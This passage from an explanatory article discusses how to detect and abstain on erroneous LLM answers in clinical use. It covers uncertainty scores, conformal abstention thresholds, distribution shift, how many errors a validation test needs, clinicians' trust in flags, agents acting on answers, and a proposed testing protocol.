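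| Clinical questions, interpretations supplied | 0.600 | 0.762 |
| Clinical questions, interpretations generated | 0.687 | 0.648 |

The third row covers 109 questions, each put to five models at four temperatures. Instability did better than plain spread in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and temperature. All three exceptions involved Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, whose errors seemed to come from repeating the same wrong output. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference queries for the alternative interpretations, so its accuracy of 89–93%, compared with 53–79% for the other models, may partly reflect agreement with itself.

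The last row is closest to real use because the software had to find the interpretations itself. The advantage disappeared in that test, and the difference between the two scores was not statistically significant.

### What each flag should trigger

An operator can't tell from a single score whether to question the user or check the query, so the two CLUES scores could still be useful. In the test with generated interpretations, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi divided the 2,180 answers at the median of each score.

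| Ambiguity | Instability | Recommended response | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Give the answer | 542 | 8 (1.5%) |
| High | Low | Ask for clarification | 548 | 18 (3.3%) |
| Low | High | Have a person review the query | 550 | 21 (3.8%) |
| High | High | Clarify and review | 540 | 48 (8.9%) |

A reviewer who checked only the last group would read a quarter of the answers and find 48 of the 95 errors, or about one error for every 11 answers read. The error rate among the remaining answers would be 2.9%, compared with 4.4% overall. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi consider this twice as efficient as checking at random, but not good enough for fully automated triage.

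Dividing at the median also makes half of all questions "ambiguous" by definition. Few users would tolerate being asked to clarify that often, and Ziletti and D'Ambrosi warn that such requests tire users. Their software instead picks the most plausible interpretation, using conventions such as counting each patient once, and shows the user the full reworded question to check or edit. Epidemiologists who looked at these rewordings found them appropriate.

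The study didn't measure whether the recommended responses correct errors. The closest evidence, a comparison of accuracy with and without the automatic rewording, is mixed. Rewording raised accuracy from 94.7% to 95.4% when the model worked alone, but lowered it from 96.9% to 95.6% when the software also retrieved reference material. Clarification from the user may help more than automatic rewording, which relies on a guess about what the user meant.

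Retrieval also made errors harder to detect. It halved the median instability of wrong answers, from 0.104 to 0.052, and for one model, GPT-OSS, it fell from 0.296 to 0.025.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The median is an arbitrary cut-off. Conformal abstention instead picks a threshold that keeps errors below a level the operator has set in advance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) does this with a small set of held-out questions and labelled responses. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) writes the rule as

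abstain if g(X) < λ,

where g(X) is a confidence score for the question X and λ is the threshold.

To find λ, software tries different values on n labelled cases and counts the wrong answers that each would let through. In a standard version of the calculation, it chooses the lowest λ for which

(wrong answers let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the model gets the next case wrong. With 999 labelled cases and α = 2%, the threshold may let through up to 19 wrong answers.

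This formula limits errors per question asked, whereas a doctor will care about errors per answer given. If the software answers only 500 of the 999 questions and 19 of those answers are wrong, the doctor sees an error rate of 3.8%. To keep that rate below α, the threshold has to satisfy a stricter condition:

P(answered and wrong) ≤ α × P(answered).

This is harder to guarantee, because a stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate among the answers given. If a model is most confident in a few repeated errors, raising the threshold removes right answers and leaves those errors. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) cites COIN, which handles this problem with an upper confidence bound on the error rate, so the limit holds with high probability. The paper's own method takes less computation, but its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact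 only as the number of labelled cases grows.

None of these calculations improves the underlying score. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes conformal risk control as a layer that can go on top of any score. It shows that if a model's error rate is far above the target, any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution of cases must abstain heavily. In the earlier example, 680 unanimous answers had the same score and 12% of them were wrong, so an operator who wanted an error rate of 5% would have to withhold all of them.

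### When new cases differ from the old ones

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. A new kind of underspecified input can violate that assumption without any visible sign.

In an invented example, a hospital sets its threshold on questions about adult doses. The software answers 80% of them, and 2% of its answers are wrong. A children's ward then starts using the system, and its questions leave out the child's weight. The model assumes an adult's weight every time, so its answers agree and all of them pass the threshold. If the new questions make up 100 of the next 1,000, the software gives 720 answers to the old kind, about 14 of them wrong, and 100 answers to the new kind, all wrong. The error rate among its answers rises from 2% to 14%. Its abstention rate falls from 20% to 18%, so anyone who monitored only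 that figure might conclude the system had improved.

Less drastic changes can also break the guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a shift towards harder questions, with difficulty measured by a separate model. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 31–39% of trials, while separate thresholds for each group kept it at or near the limit.

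Group thresholds can leave more questions unanswered, though. In another of the paper's tests, the system answered 85% of questions with a single threshold and exceeded the limit in 11% of trials. With separate thresholds for each combination of subject and difficulty, it never exceeded the limit but answered only 48% of questions. Group thresholds also require the operator to know the groups beforehand, and in the invented hospital nobody had defined a group for children with no recorded weight.

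*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested the worst case by reordering the test questions to make control as hard as possible. Twelve of its 16 settings used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the other four used school maths. Each setting had ten runs. The table shows four of the nine methods.

| Method | Settings where the error limit was broken | Settings with no answers at all | Average error rate |
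|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14 | 0 | 16.0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 | 13.7% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 4.2% |
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 3.2% |

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its threshold as it learns which answers were wrong, but this didn't help when the order was adversarial. The paper's own method never exceeded the limit, but it gave no answers in more than half of the settings. That is right if no safe threshold exists, but it would be no use to a clinic.

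These orderings are much harsher than those of an ordinary working day, but in other ways the test was easier than real practice. Exam questions describe the case in full and have an answer key, and the experiments assumed a checker that always marks answers correctly. In a clinic, the record may omit the fact that decides the answer, and it may take months to find out whether an answer was right.

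### How many errors a test needs

A detector that misses nothing in a test may still miss errors later. Suppose it catches all of 300 known errors. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a detector catches all 300 known errors in a test, the test still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate of about 1%. A single miss raises this limit to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the detector would have to catch all of about 3,000 known errors.

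Collecting that many errors takes a lot of expert time when the model is usually right. At the 4.4% error rate in the CLUES test, experts would have to check nearly 6,900 answers to find 300 errors.

The formula also assumes the errors are independent. The 95 errors in the CLUES test came from 109 questions, each answered in 20 combinations of model and set-up. If one model gets a question wrong, another may well get it wrong too, so those 95 errors are weaker evidence than errors on 95 different questions would be.

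A large total number of errors also doesn't help with a rare type of case. If only five of the 300 errors involve a missing weight and the detector catches all five, its miss rate for that type could still be as high as 45%.

### The person who receives the flag

A detector can make a workplace less safe even if it finds real errors. Suppose an assistant in a clinic gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. The doctors check a random 40% of the answers and recognise every error they check, so they catch about 20. The clinic then installs a detector that catches 30% of errors, and the doctors stop checking any answer it doesn't flag, so they now catch 15. A detector is worth installing only if it catches more errors than people stop catching when they check less.

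Readers may trust unflagged answers because of how chatbots write. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They suggest that tools for verifying answers could restore some scepticism.

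Knowing an answer's origin can also influence specialists. In a study described in PsyPost's *startling study finds people overtrust ai generated medical advice*, experts rated AI-written medical answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source. So the presence or absence of a detector's flag can probably influence their judgement too.

There is some evidence that warnings work as intended. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment with 419 people that a warning made hallucinated text seem less accurate but did not have the same effect on genuine text. But people in an experiment see warnings only for a short time. When errors are rare, a detector can easily raise ten false alarms for each real error, and a doctor who reads that many has good reason to start ignoring its warnings.

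The content of the flag probably matters too. A doctor who reads "The record does not give the patient's weight" knows what to look up. A single uncertainty score supports only a vaguer message such as "Low confidence", which leaves the doctor to work out what is wrong.

### When an answer becomes an action

An agent may act on an answer before anyone has read it. If a chatbot invents a dog's weight and recommends a dose of prednisone, the owner may still notice the error, but an agent that invents the same weight may send the order to a pharmacy.

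Kirchhof and colleagues wrote their paper on underspecification with agents in mind. In Tang and colleagues' summary, the uncertainty can concern either the intended task or missing context. The request "Sort out the dog's prednisone" has both problems, because it leaves out the dose and whether the agent should place an order or only find a price. Kirchhof and colleagues want agents to ask follow-up questions and express their uncertainty in words as well as numbers.

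Small risks add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of an undetected error, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A detector with a 10% false alarm rate would also interrupt the same task needlessly about five times. It therefore makes sense to put the strictest check just before a step that is hard to reverse, such as sending a prescription, and to let the agent look things up more freely.

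Conformal guarantees are harder to apply to an agent, because its actions change what it reads next. Once it writes an invented weight into a form, later steps use that weight as fact. The model's answers may then agree with one another and with the form, so a detector that checks one step at a time is unlikely to catch the error.

### A test protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis of the evidence above and not an established standard.

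1. Before anyone sees the detector's scores, decide what counts as an error and what each kind of flag will trigger. For the dermatitis question, this includes deciding whether a count based on age at diagnosis is acceptable when the user didn't specify it.
2. Collect real questions and records from the place where the detector will run, without filling in their gaps. Set thresholds on the earlier cases and test on the later ones.
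3. Have two specialists label every answer without seeing its score. They should record separately whether the answer is wrong, whether the question has several readings, and whether the record lacks a necessary fact.
4. Add cases with known faults. Delete one necessary fact, such as a weight, a date or an allergy, from complete records, and keep at least one type of deletion out of the data used to set the threshold. Include records that contradict themselves, since Hajji and colleagues used passages of this kind in the tests where semantic entropy generally failed.
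5. Report the share of errors caught and the share of right answers flagged for each type of fault, and separately for wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. A claim that the detector misses no more than 1% of a given type needs about 300 different errors of that type and no misses.
6. Compare staff who have the detector with staff who don't, on similar cases. Measure the errors left in their final decisions, the time they spend, and how often they check unflagged answers.
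7. Test an agent on whole tasks in a copy of the real system, where its actions have no outside effect. Count the harmful actions it completes as well as the wrong statements it makes.
8. After launch, have specialists regularly check a random sample of unflagged answers. If 300 contain no errors, the error rate among unflagged answers is probably below 1%. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the group of users changes.
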